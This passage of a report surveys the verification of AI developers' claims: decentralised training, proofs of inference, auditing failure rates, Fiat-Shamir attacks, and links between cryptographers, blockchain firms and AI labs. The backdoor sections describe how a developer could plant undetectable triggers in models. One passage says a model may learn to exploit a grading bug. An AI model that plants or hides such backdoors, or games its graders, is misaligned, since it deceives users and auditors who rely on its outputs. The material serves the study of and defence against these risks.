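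Anyone could join through the Bittensor blockchain, so the network needed a way to reject useless or malicious updates. A program called a validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. It also compared how much the update helped on the participant's assigned data and on other data. If the update helped more on the other data, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work.

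The finished model, Covenant-72B, was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against 84.3%. This is an achievement for a network of strangers, although each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

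Pluralis, another company in this field, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on mostly consumer chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training used 330 machines over 40 days. The system divided the model into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the training error stayed close to that of a conventional run.

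Pluralis argues that the model's value stays with the people who trained it because no participant holds the whole model. The company still had a central role, since a single program, the Authorizer, controlled which machines could join, and Pluralis hosted the service that saved copies of the model. Covenant-72B also had central points. A validator chose which updates counted, and participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company.

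These decentralised training runs are small by the standards of leading developers. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, around an eightieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold for leading models. At those rates, the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up this decade because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

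Large companies can use similar methods without giving up any control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model with nobody in charge. NVIDIA, for example, has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres. Progress in training over long distances therefore doesn't necessarily spread power more widely.

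### The missing cost comparison

Networks that rent out chips mostly compete on price. According to Allen and colleagues, Theta advertised savings of 50 to 70% in late 2025, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud service. But a job on cheap chips can still be expensive if they spend much of their time waiting for data. Allen and colleagues want networks to report the cost of finishing a job, which they found decentralised training projects typically leave out. They couldn't determine how efficient Covenant-72B's training was compared with training in a single data centre.

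Avraham and colleagues have since partly answered this. Their network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional system of H100s with the same nominal computing power, so its computing power would have to be 37% cheaper to break even. Training would cost about 21% less than in a data centre with a 50% discount, and about 52% less with a 70% discount. These figures are rough, because the discounts come from other networks and the calculation leaves out internet charges and the machines that Pluralis ran itself. The result might also be much worse for a larger model or a less carefully designed system.

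Running a finished model suits these networks better, because it needs fewer chips and much less communication. Allen and colleagues suggest jobs that can wait, such as summarising meetings or reviewing documents.

Advocates have answered the doubts about feasibility more fully than those about cost. Pluralis's *Decentralized Training Looms* accepts that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data centre, but argues that no fundamental technical barrier prevents decentralised training. Covenant-72B and Pluralis's own model support this, at least for models of their size. a16z crypto argues that the high price of computation on blockchains has pushed developers to make proofs more efficient, which helps everyone who uses them. FlashProve, for example, relies on a family of proofs that blockchain networks also use.

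Some advocates would accept a higher cost in return for a system that no government or company can shut down. The same property is a problem for regulators, because many proposals for overseeing AI assume that large training runs happen in a few big data centres, which are easy to find. Epoch AI warns that decentralised training limits which models such rules can cover. An inspector could not have attached monitoring devices to every machine that trained Covenant-72B, although a regulator could have approached Cloudflare, which stored the updates.

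## What a valid proof leaves unproved

An inspector who could verify every step of a training run and every answer would know exactly what a developer had computed, but would not yet know whether the model was safe. The argument for this limit is short:

1. A valid proof shows that someone carried out a stated computation correctly.
2. "This model is safe" is not a stated computation.
3. A proof therefore supports a claim about safety only as far as the test or specification behind it captures what people mean by safety.

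Allen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car whose owner wants it to stop at stop signs. A programmer turns that wish into a program that examines camera images. A proof can show that the program ran on a given image and produced a given command, but not that the program does what the owner wanted. If the program fails to recognise a sign behind a branch, the car will drive past it and the proof will still be valid.

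### How much of safety people can define

The claim that safety is not a computation is the easiest to dispute, because people can define parts of safety precisely. A robustness certificate, for example, covers every input in a range. For language models, the usual substitute is a rate, such as the share of answers that human raters judge harmful. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) observes that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that a score was calculated correctly, and has rarely established how a model performs on the wider population of inputs. The paper describes ways for an auditor to check such a rate with little work.

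Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, but the true figure is 78%. An auditor working alone would have to mark about 4,500 answers to tell these rates apart reliably. The auditor can instead draw 10,000 questions at random and have the developer mark the answers. About 7,800 will be right, so the developer has to mark about 200 wrong answers as right to support its claim. If the auditor re-marks 150 answers chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these false marks. In general, to detect an overstatement of size g, the developer has to mark on the order of 1/g² answers and the auditor only on the order of 1/g.

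The auditor still has to collect the questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this when the questions come from real users. A public program can instead generate the questions from a lottery result announced after the developer has fixed the model, and any number of auditors can reuse the same marked set. But the audit result then applies to generated questions, which may differ from what people ask, especially in unusual cases.

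Disagreement between raters further limits the method's precision. If the auditor's raters and the developer's flatly disagree about 1% of answers, the method reliably catches only errors larger than two percentage points.

A developer can therefore give good evidence that a model responds harmfully to fewer than, say, 5% of ordinary requests. That may be the claim that matters for a product whose failures are frequent and minor, but a low average failure rate is much less reassuring when a single failure could be serious.

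### Failures that the test did not contain

Suppose a developer commits to its model's weights, an auditor then chooses 10,000 questions, and the developer proves every answer. The model passes, but in use it misbehaves on one request in a million. The chance that the test contained such a request was about 1%. Raising that chance to 95% would take three million questions, and one H100 would need about 320 days to prove the answers at FlashProve's batch rate.

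Even that would not help against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when an input contains an attacker's chosen trigger. Random questions would practically never contain the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no efficient method can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

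One of their constructions can plant a backdoor in any classifier, assuming only that digital signatures are secure. Someone who can send inputs to the model but can't see its weights has no feasible way to find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Seeing several altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make a new one. However, the backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from an auditor who reads the weights.

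A stronger result does cover that auditor, even one who also has the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, networks with a single hidden layer and models that use a method called random Fourier features. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. To detect this, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For the network, the problem is to find a hidden pattern in random data. For the Fourier model, it involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems.

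The stronger result means that a developer could truthfully prove it trained a model by running the agreed program on the agreed data, and still deliver a backdoored model. The June 2026 design for auditing large runs requires the developer to commit to its source of random numbers, but that helps only if the developer couldn't choose the source to suit itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the numbers, that the developer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. These remedies suit a customer who specifies the training and only rents computing power. They help much less when the developer also chooses the data and the method, as the leading AI developers do.

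Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of deep networks, again assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. They also report that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, someone without the key can fool the model at least as well as the key's owner, a weakness Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Other researchers have similar results for some language models, but use a technique that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. These results rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but they don't show that leading models contain undetectable ones.

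### Recovering or removing a backdoor

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than one who controls the training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model by example which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it from the attacker's examples either.

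Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When Kaneko chose the key so that learning the rule required solving a hard lattice-type problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs examples of working triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. The result also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, so it is more reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a training set than about a dishonest developer.

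A defender may not need to find the backdoor at all. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. It builds on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 37 and 45, a user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program three questions:

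- 37 + 62, which gives 99
- 45 − 62, which gives 83 (modulo 100)
- 99 + 83, which gives 82, the correct answer.

The random number cancels out. An attacker who has sabotaged the program's answer to 37 + 45 gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that question. The three answers are all right at once about 61% of the time, and the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result.

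The researchers prove that similar methods work when the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, for example when they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a shallow decision tree. These assumptions are about the task, not the model, so a dishonest developer can't violate them. A simple credit-scoring formula might qualify. Nobody knows how to split a request for medical advice into random requests whose answers combine into the right one. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

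### Proving the answer instead of the computation

For some tasks, a user can check the answer without knowing anything about the model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove it correct to a short, human-written checking program.

The idea was tested on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. To prove this, the model supplies two more numbers, −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model answers 3, no proof can pass, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

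The model was a small GPT with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. On 1,000 pairs that it had not seen in training, the results were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

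In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model tried to produce proofs and learned from those that the checker accepted. This took about four million training steps in one run, compared with 100,000 for the method that included intermediate steps.

Checking the answer itself solves the backdoor problem for tasks of this kind. The checker rejects wrong answers on every input, including those with a trigger, so a backdoor can at worst stop the model from producing a valid proof. The user doesn't need a commitment to the weights or a training record, and the model's owner can replace the model without invalidating the guarantee.

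Formal mathematics suits this approach well because a program can check each step of a proof. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system that solved 86.9% of its test problems using Claude Haiku 5.5 and 82.8% using GPT-6 Luna. With Claude, five independent attempts per problem solved 175 problems, and a search guided by the checker's feedback solved another 37.

Checkers of this type exist in theory for a very wide range of yes-or-no problems, but in practice someone has to write one for each task. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores checkers that learn from data instead, which could extend the approach to tasks that nobody can specify exactly. But a learned checker can make mistakes, so the user no longer has a guarantee that holds for every input.

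A good checker doesn't remove the need for a good specification. A program that provably sorts patients by age may still be a bad way to decide whom to treat first.

### How a proof system can accept a false statement

The discussion so far depends on a valid proof showing that the stated computation was performed. For most systems in use, whether a proof shows this depends on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which a hash function supplies the verifier's random numbers. In the usual security argument, this function is perfectly random, but a real one is a fixed program that the prover can study.

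Cryptographers had long known of proof systems in which this difference lets a cheat prove false statements, but these were all artificial systems designed to fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found an attack on a standard protocol. The attack works only if the attacker chooses a specially built computation to prove, so a host can't use it to forge a proof about just any program.

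Experts disagree about the danger. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived", but writes that the result rules out general security proofs for the transformation. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev is more worried, and told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use the attack to steal money (*Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*, 2025). Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, has since found further limits, involving a common format for describing computations to a proof system.

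For AI proofs, the verifier can approve an ordinary architecture in advance and require the host to use it. This leaves less room for a specially built computation, but it is not a complete defence because the host still chooses the weights.

Programming mistakes are a more immediate risk. A security audit of one deployed verifier found that it calculated a random challenge from too little of the preceding exchange. Before the developers fixed this, a dishonest prover could have used it to forge proofs of false statements.

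### A correct proof about a faulty program

A proof system can also work perfectly while the program it covers is wrong. In spring 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced a very efficient circuit for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many signatures and cryptocurrencies. The group kept the circuit secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that a simulator had run it correctly on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations.

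Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a valid proof of an apparently much better circuit, as its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* recounts. The circuit supposedly used 8.3 million operations instead of 17 million, and none of an especially resource-intensive kind, of which Google's best circuit needed 2.1 million. No such circuit existed. Bugs in the simulator let a malformed circuit run operations uncounted and break the rules of quantum computing. The forged circuit actually contained almost six million of the resource-intensive operations. Google repaired the simulator, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

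The underlying proof system had worked, since the simulator had run and reported those numbers. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way. If the program that marks a coding test has a bug, a model may learn to exploit it, and the developer can then produce a valid proof of a perfect score. Azkaban's rounding example is a milder case, in which the proof is valid but the calculation gives the wrong result.

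Computer-checked mathematics helps with some of these errors. Succinct, the company that makes the proof system Google used, had Claude translate the main theorems behind a new privacy tool into Lean, the language that FlashProve's team also used. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this exposed an error in a 30-page argument, where one protocol gave a slightly weaker privacy guarantee than the paper claimed. Most of the difficulty was in the definitions. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists", or described attackers who knew less than real ones would. As with FlashProve, people had to read the definitions to catch such mistakes.

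### What the AI discoveries of autumn 2026 change

Commitments and SNARKs also rely on certain mathematical problems being infeasible to solve. Two AI results in autumn 2026 raised the question of whether those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which a solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version, and have now lost that support.

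Some cryptographic assumptions are affected too. An attacker can rewrite the task of finding an input with a given hash as a 3-SAT puzzle, so for sufficiently simple families of hash functions, the work can't grow exponentially with hash length. Theorists who assumed exponential growth will have to weaken their claims.

The refutation by itself gives no practical attack on Merkle trees or on hash-based proofs such as FlashProve's, which use hash functions of a fixed size. A puzzle for SHA-256, a common hash function, has tens of thousands of variables. A new algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables would need about 2^3,200 steps for 50,000 variables, while brute force can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash in about 2^128 steps.

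Lattice-based cryptography normally requires only that no algorithm solves certain problems in polynomial time, and Bogdanov and colleagues state their own assumption this way. An algorithm for 3-SAT can be faster than exponential time and still much slower than polynomial time. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the open P versus NP question. A practical polynomial-time algorithm for it would break hash functions, signatures and nearly everything built on them.

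The second result concerned RSA, an older system for encryption and signatures that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In November, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents guided by human experts had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, according to a report on Digg. One lets attackers bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. A model signature or attestation report that relied on such a key would now deserve less trust, but 1024-bit keys were already obsolete. Hash-based commitments and proofs don't use RSA, and most other SNARKs rely on elliptic curves.

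Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about predictions. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic tool and that nobody expected them to. The RSA work came only four months later, though it doesn't quite contradict them, since it concerned legacy keys and needed human guidance. Designers who expect people to rely on a proof for decades have good reason to make its hash functions and signature schemes easy to replace.

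Quantum computers pose a more specific threat to elliptic curves. Google's group concluded that the first capable machines could break an elliptic-curve key in as little as nine minutes. A forger with such a machine could also produce false proofs in many of the most compact SNARK systems, including the one Google used to publish this result. Proofs recorded in a public log before such a machine existed would remain good evidence, because their log entries would predate the means of forging them.

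## How separate cryptographers, blockchain developers and AI developers have been

The people who design proofs, protected hardware and ledgers mostly work outside the companies whose models they hope to check. Five kinds of public evidence help show how far apart the groups are: shared papers, shared conferences, moves between employers, funding, and tools that reach products. Tools that reach products deserve the most weight because a company that builds one in has to pay for the computation, maintain the code and answer for any failures, while attending a conference takes only a day or two.

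### What nobody seems to have counted

The number of papers that cryptographers and AI developers have written together would be an obvious measure of how separate they have been, but nobody appears to have published a count. There also seems to be no count of machine-learning papers in the preprint archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), where many cryptographers first post their work, or of cryptography papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

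*Measuring Technological Convergence in Encryption Technologies with Proximity Indices* (Tavazzi, Percia David and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest study, and it covers cryptography and blockchains. It used keywords, citation rates and collaborations from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to estimate how close various encryption technologies are to one another. It found that blockchain and public-key cryptography were moving significantly closer together. A similar calculation for cryptography and machine learning would be useful.

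Even a good count of joint papers would be hard to interpret. Many papers that combine cryptography and machine learning use machine learning to attack ciphers, or encryption to protect training data, and have nothing to do with checking an AI developer's claims. Google and Microsoft employ both cryptographers and people who build models, so a joint paper may involve only one company. The remaining evidence is mostly individual cases, which can show that contact took place but not how common it was.

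### Cryptographers and the blockchain industry

Academic cryptographers and blockchain companies work together routinely, at least on zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware. The IC3 survey by Allen and colleagues has 25 authors, of whom 19 list a university and five list a blockchain company. IC3's purpose is to bring universities and the blockchain industry together, so the two groups are less mixed elsewhere than its author list suggests, but the convergence that Tavazzi and colleagues measured is also evidence that they work together.

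The two groups publish in different places. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) measured how much time and memory six proof systems needed for simple neural networks of increasing size. All the authors worked at Modulus Labs, a start-up that sold proofs for machine learning. They put the paper on the company's GitHub page in January 2023 but submitted it to the IACR archive only in May 2026, so a cryptographer who relied on the archive would have missed it for more than three years.

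### The blockchain industry and AI developers

Blockchain developers have been further from AI developers. In 2016 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called for more contact in his essay *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. Cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and payments that keep a blockchain's users honest, and "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival. In a passage quoted in *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), Buterin argues that both fields face the same problem of controlling a complex and clever system with a simple one that is hard to change. A blockchain's fixed rules have to restrain ingenious traders, while a fixed goal would have to restrain a superintelligent AI.

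Buterin thought that some habits of blockchain developers could carry over to AI, such as building delays into important decisions and having several teams write the same program independently. The essay is evidence that a well-placed observer saw too little contact in 2016. But Buterin was addressing researchers who worried about future AI, few of whom built AI systems, and his subject was controlling AI rather than checking which model a host had run. Some contact already existed, since Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, commented on an early version.

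A meeting on 7 May 2023 brought more of these people together at Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro that Buterin had started. According to the programme, the speakers included Buterin, two people from Flashbots, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI. Daniel Kang argued that zero-knowledge proofs, which had so far been used in practice mostly on blockchains, could also be used to audit AI providers such as OpenAI. Aaronson was the only speaker whose programme entry mentions work at a leading AI developer, so the meeting connected blockchain developers mainly with AI safety researchers.

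The early zkML business also depended heavily on blockchains. *These researchers are terrified of A.I* (Weiss, 2023) describes how Daniel Shorr, then a student at Stanford, saw an image generated by Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and concluded that only cryptography could keep such powerful algorithms accountable. Shorr founded Modulus Labs with two friends. One of their first projects was for AI Arena, a video game in which players train AI fighters and the winner of a bout receives cryptocurrency. A proof would show that the fighter in a bout was the one the player had trained.

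Investors also had blockchains in mind. Ali Yahya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Weiss that, as an investor, he was interested only in zkML's uses on blockchains. CoinDesk (2023) reported in November that Modulus had raised $6 million in a round led by Variant and 1kx, two funds that specialise in blockchain companies. The smaller backers included the Ethereum Foundation, Polygon and Solana. Shorr expected the technology to spread beyond blockchains, but the company's first customers and most of its money came from the blockchain industry.

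Worldcoin, now called World, was another backer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. World scans people's irises to show that they are human, and issues its own cryptocurrency. By May 2023 it was using zero-knowledge proofs with machine learning (zkML) in its iris-scanning technology. By then, one of its developers had also started an online zkML group, and its foundation planned to fund research. In December 2024 Modulus joined Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, as an applied research team. ID Tech Wire reported that the two companies had been working together since spring 2023.

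A company that set out to hold AI algorithms accountable ended up working for a company co-founded by the head of a leading AI developer. Biometric Update's *Firm using cryptography to keep AI accountable joins World via TFH acquisition* describes its task there as helping to tell people from bots, by letting a user's own phone carry out part of the identity check and prove that it had done so correctly. World and OpenAI are separate companies, and the acquisition did not give OpenAI's customers a way to check its models.

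Illia Polosukhin went the other way, from AI to blockchains. In 2017, while at Google, Polosukhin co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Polosukhin then co-founded NEAR as an AI company, which switched to building a blockchain the following year. Money and equipment have also moved between the two fields. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators later sold the shares. CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to OpenAI and others, started out mining Ethereum. These links are substantial, but none of them put a blockchain or a proof system into an AI developer's main products.

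In the IC3 survey, which gives the broadest judgement on adoption, Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that mainstream AI developers had not yet made significant use of the blockchain industry's ideas for decentralised governance or for managing infrastructure without a central operator. In practice, the leading developers don't let token holders vote on how their models behave or train those models on chips rented from strangers over a blockchain. Allen and colleagues know the blockchain side well, but they did not poll AI companies. They were more optimistic about zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware, which blockchain developers use widely and AI developers could adopt without a blockchain.

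### Cryptographers and AI developers before 2026

Large technology companies employed cryptographers long before they sold chatbots, and some of those cryptographers worked on machine learning. In 2016 a team mostly from Microsoft presented CryptoNets at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The system recognized handwritten digits in encrypted pictures, using a form of encryption that lets a server add and multiply numbers it can't decrypt. The team had to build the neural network from those two operations, so it replaced the usual non-linear steps with squaring. The network identified 99% of the digits correctly and took about 250 seconds to process a batch of up to 4,096 pictures.

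In 2017 Google researchers published a method called secure aggregation at a leading security conference. It helps Google train a model on data from many phones while seeing only the sum of the phones' updates. Suppose three phones want to send the numbers 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds to its message and the other subtracts:

- Phone A shares 10 with phone B and 7 with phone C, and sends 3 + 10 + 7 = 20.
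- Phone B also shares 2 with phone C, and sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3.
- Phone C sends 4 − 7 − 2 = −5.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the three messages add up to 12, the sum of the original numbers. The actual protocol uses arithmetic modulo a large number so that each message looks random, and it still works if some phones lose their connection. Google has used it to train models for Android phones, so this cryptographic tool did reach the products of a company that now develops leading models.

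Both projects protect users' data but give them no assurance about the model. A server could process the encrypted digits with a network that costs less to run, and the user would have no proof of the substitution. Cryptographers and AI developers did have early contact, but much of it concerned privacy.

Checking developers' claims received more attention in 2020, when Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Miles Brundage, the first author, worked at OpenAI, and the other authors came from about 30 organisations. The report proposed ten ways to make claims about AI systems easier to verify, including security features for AI chips and shared tools for privacy-preserving machine learning. Its authors included Ben Laurie, who had helped create Certificate Transparency and co-written DeepMind's 2017 plan for auditing the use of patient data, and Andrew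 Trask, who founded OpenMined and also worked at DeepMind. The report brought the right people together but did not supply a working system.

OpenAI then brought in Aaronson to work on AI safety and theoretical computer science. One project was a text watermark that uses a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool. For each candidate next token, the function uses a secret key to turn that candidate and the last few tokens into a number r between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The program then computes r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest result.

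For example, suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. If the function returns 0.5 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", the results are about 0.42 and 0.08, and the program picks "cat". If it returns 0.3 and 0.9, the results are about 0.22 and 0.59, and the program picks "dog". Over many random draws, the program picks "cat" 80% of the time, which matches the model's probability, so the watermark need not make the text worse. But the function tends to return high values for the chosen words. Someone with the key can recompute these values and find that they average well above 0.5, which would almost never happen with a long piece of ordinary text.

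The contact was close, since a prominent theorist worked on the problem inside OpenAI. The company built a prototype, but by August 2024 had still not released it in ChatGPT, so the work had produced nothing that customers could use. OpenMined's work with Anthropic in 2024 was similar, because it tested a way of auditing secret models but used GPT-2 as a stand-in.

### What the leading vendors sold in 2026

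The most systematic evidence about products comes from Ansari's September 2026 study, which used documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None of the four vendors offered zkML. Ansari rated it as needing further research, which means it is roughly five to ten years from being ready for use. The documentation dates from 22 May 2026, before Anthropic released FlashProve. FlashProve is a prototype rather than a product, but it makes that estimate look too pessimistic for short requests.

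The study found more use of protected hardware, though not in the services that most business customers use. Google and Amazon rent out machines with trusted execution environments, but neither let customers of its model services check that a model had run inside one. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such service. The study covers the interfaces sold to software developers, so it leaves out Google's attested service for phones. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered tools for testing models and reporting the results, but none cryptographically signed them.

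AI developers use cryptography to protect their own systems. Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic signs that reasoning. When a customer's program sends the reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic can check that it came from Claude. Google does something similar, and one of its Gemini models rejects a request if a required signature is missing. These signatures help the vendor detect altered text, but they don't let an outsider verify which weights produced it. The vendors have the skill to add signatures at scale, so a general unfamiliarity with cryptography doesn't explain why they lack proof products.

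### The meeting beside a security conference

The AViD workshop in May 2026 was an attempt to bring the fields together. The non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held it in San Francisco alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic security conferences. This made it easy to attend for the many security researchers already in the city. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) describes the participants as researchers, engineers and funders from machine learning, cryptography, computer systems and hardware security.

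*AViD Workshop 2026* names eleven people who gave talks or led discussions. They came from universities, the research organisation RAND, OpenMined, the AI safety training programme MATS, a company called Confidential AI, and Flashbots. More than 100 people took part, so some staff of leading AI developers may well have attended, but none of the eleven is listed as working for one.

The organisers offered quick research grants afterwards, with applications due in early June. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, was running a programme for people who wanted to start organisations in the field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, offered $10,000 for each winning policy proposal, and RAND and two companies were hiring engineers to build prototypes. Longview Philanthropy's logo appears with those of the hosts, with no explanation of what it paid for. One of its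 grantmakers, Aidan O'Gara, funds academic research on hardware security that could reduce risks from AI, according to *FAR.AI Social*, an announcement for another event.

This money came from philanthropists concerned about AI risk, who were paying for research on assurance, whereas Modulus was backed by blockchain funds paying for a product to sell to blockchain projects. Commercial investors have also taken an interest. According to noze, the proof company Attestable raised $20 million in August 2026 from investors led by Altimeter Capital and TLV Partners, neither of which specialises in blockchains. Two start-ups are too few to establish a trend, but a company that proves AI answers can now get its first large investment from outside the blockchain industry.

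### When AI developers do cryptography themselves

AI developers also came into closer contact with cryptography in 2026, as they used their models to attack cryptographic systems. In July, Anthropic published two cryptanalysis results from its model Claude Mythos. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains them for a general audience in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026).

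The first result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers that was fairly far along in an evaluation for a future standard. The attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits, so if breaking it should take 2^128 steps, it would take about 2^64. Doubling the key size could restore the security, but it would also remove much of the reason to use HAWK, whose main attraction was its efficiency. Anthropic's code took a few hours to break a weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge. The second result improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard.

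Green notes that the HAWK attack combined tools specialists already knew and required no fundamentally new mathematics. Cryptographers now have a practical reason to follow what AI developers publish, because a new model may find a weakness in a scheme they have spent years designing. Green's blog is a small example of the overlap, with posts on encrypted AI reasoning in May 2026, the privacy of Apple's AI assistant in June and these attacks in July. Such work connects the two groups, but finding flaws in a signature scheme does not help a customer check an AI model.

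### Who wrote FlashProve

FlashProve is the best single piece of evidence against the idea that these groups remain separate, because all three contributed to it. Anthropic lists eight authors:

| Tie to Anthropic | Authors |
|---|---|
| Employees | Allain and Rinberg |
| Members of its fellowship programmes | Mayer (also at MIT) and Dalal (also at Succinct) |
| None listed | Fenzi and Weissenberg (EPFL), Chiesa (EPFL and StarkWare), Christ (MIT and RESI) |

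EPFL is a university in Lausanne, Switzerland. StarkWare, which Chiesa co-founded, develops the Starknet blockchain network, and Succinct makes proof systems that blockchain projects use. Five of the eight authors list a university as their affiliation, and two list a blockchain company.

Several of them had crossed between the fields before. At the AVID workshop, Rinberg, then a Harvard researcher, presented a prototype for checking answers by recomputation, and was at Anthropic by November. Dalal had already used Claude and Lean to check Succinct's own theorems. Christ had worked on cryptographic watermarks for language models, a subject Aaronson had studied at OpenAI. In a similar move outside this group, Mihai Maruseac of the model-signing project had joined OpenAI by July 2026.

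Cryptographers and Anthropic are no longer separate in their research, though they still are in their products. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a research group that studies the risks of advanced models, published FlashProve, but Claude's customers don't receive proofs with their answers. Constantin reports that FlashProve's code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, so other developers can build on it.

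Other AI developers have had less visible contact with people who work on proofs of inference. Google let OpenMined run a private test of a Gemini model in August 2026, and it has built attestation into its service for phones. Google's quantum computing group used Succinct's proof system to publish a result about breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, but that group doesn't build Gemini. OpenAI has employed Aaronson and Maruseac, who worked on watermarks and signatures.

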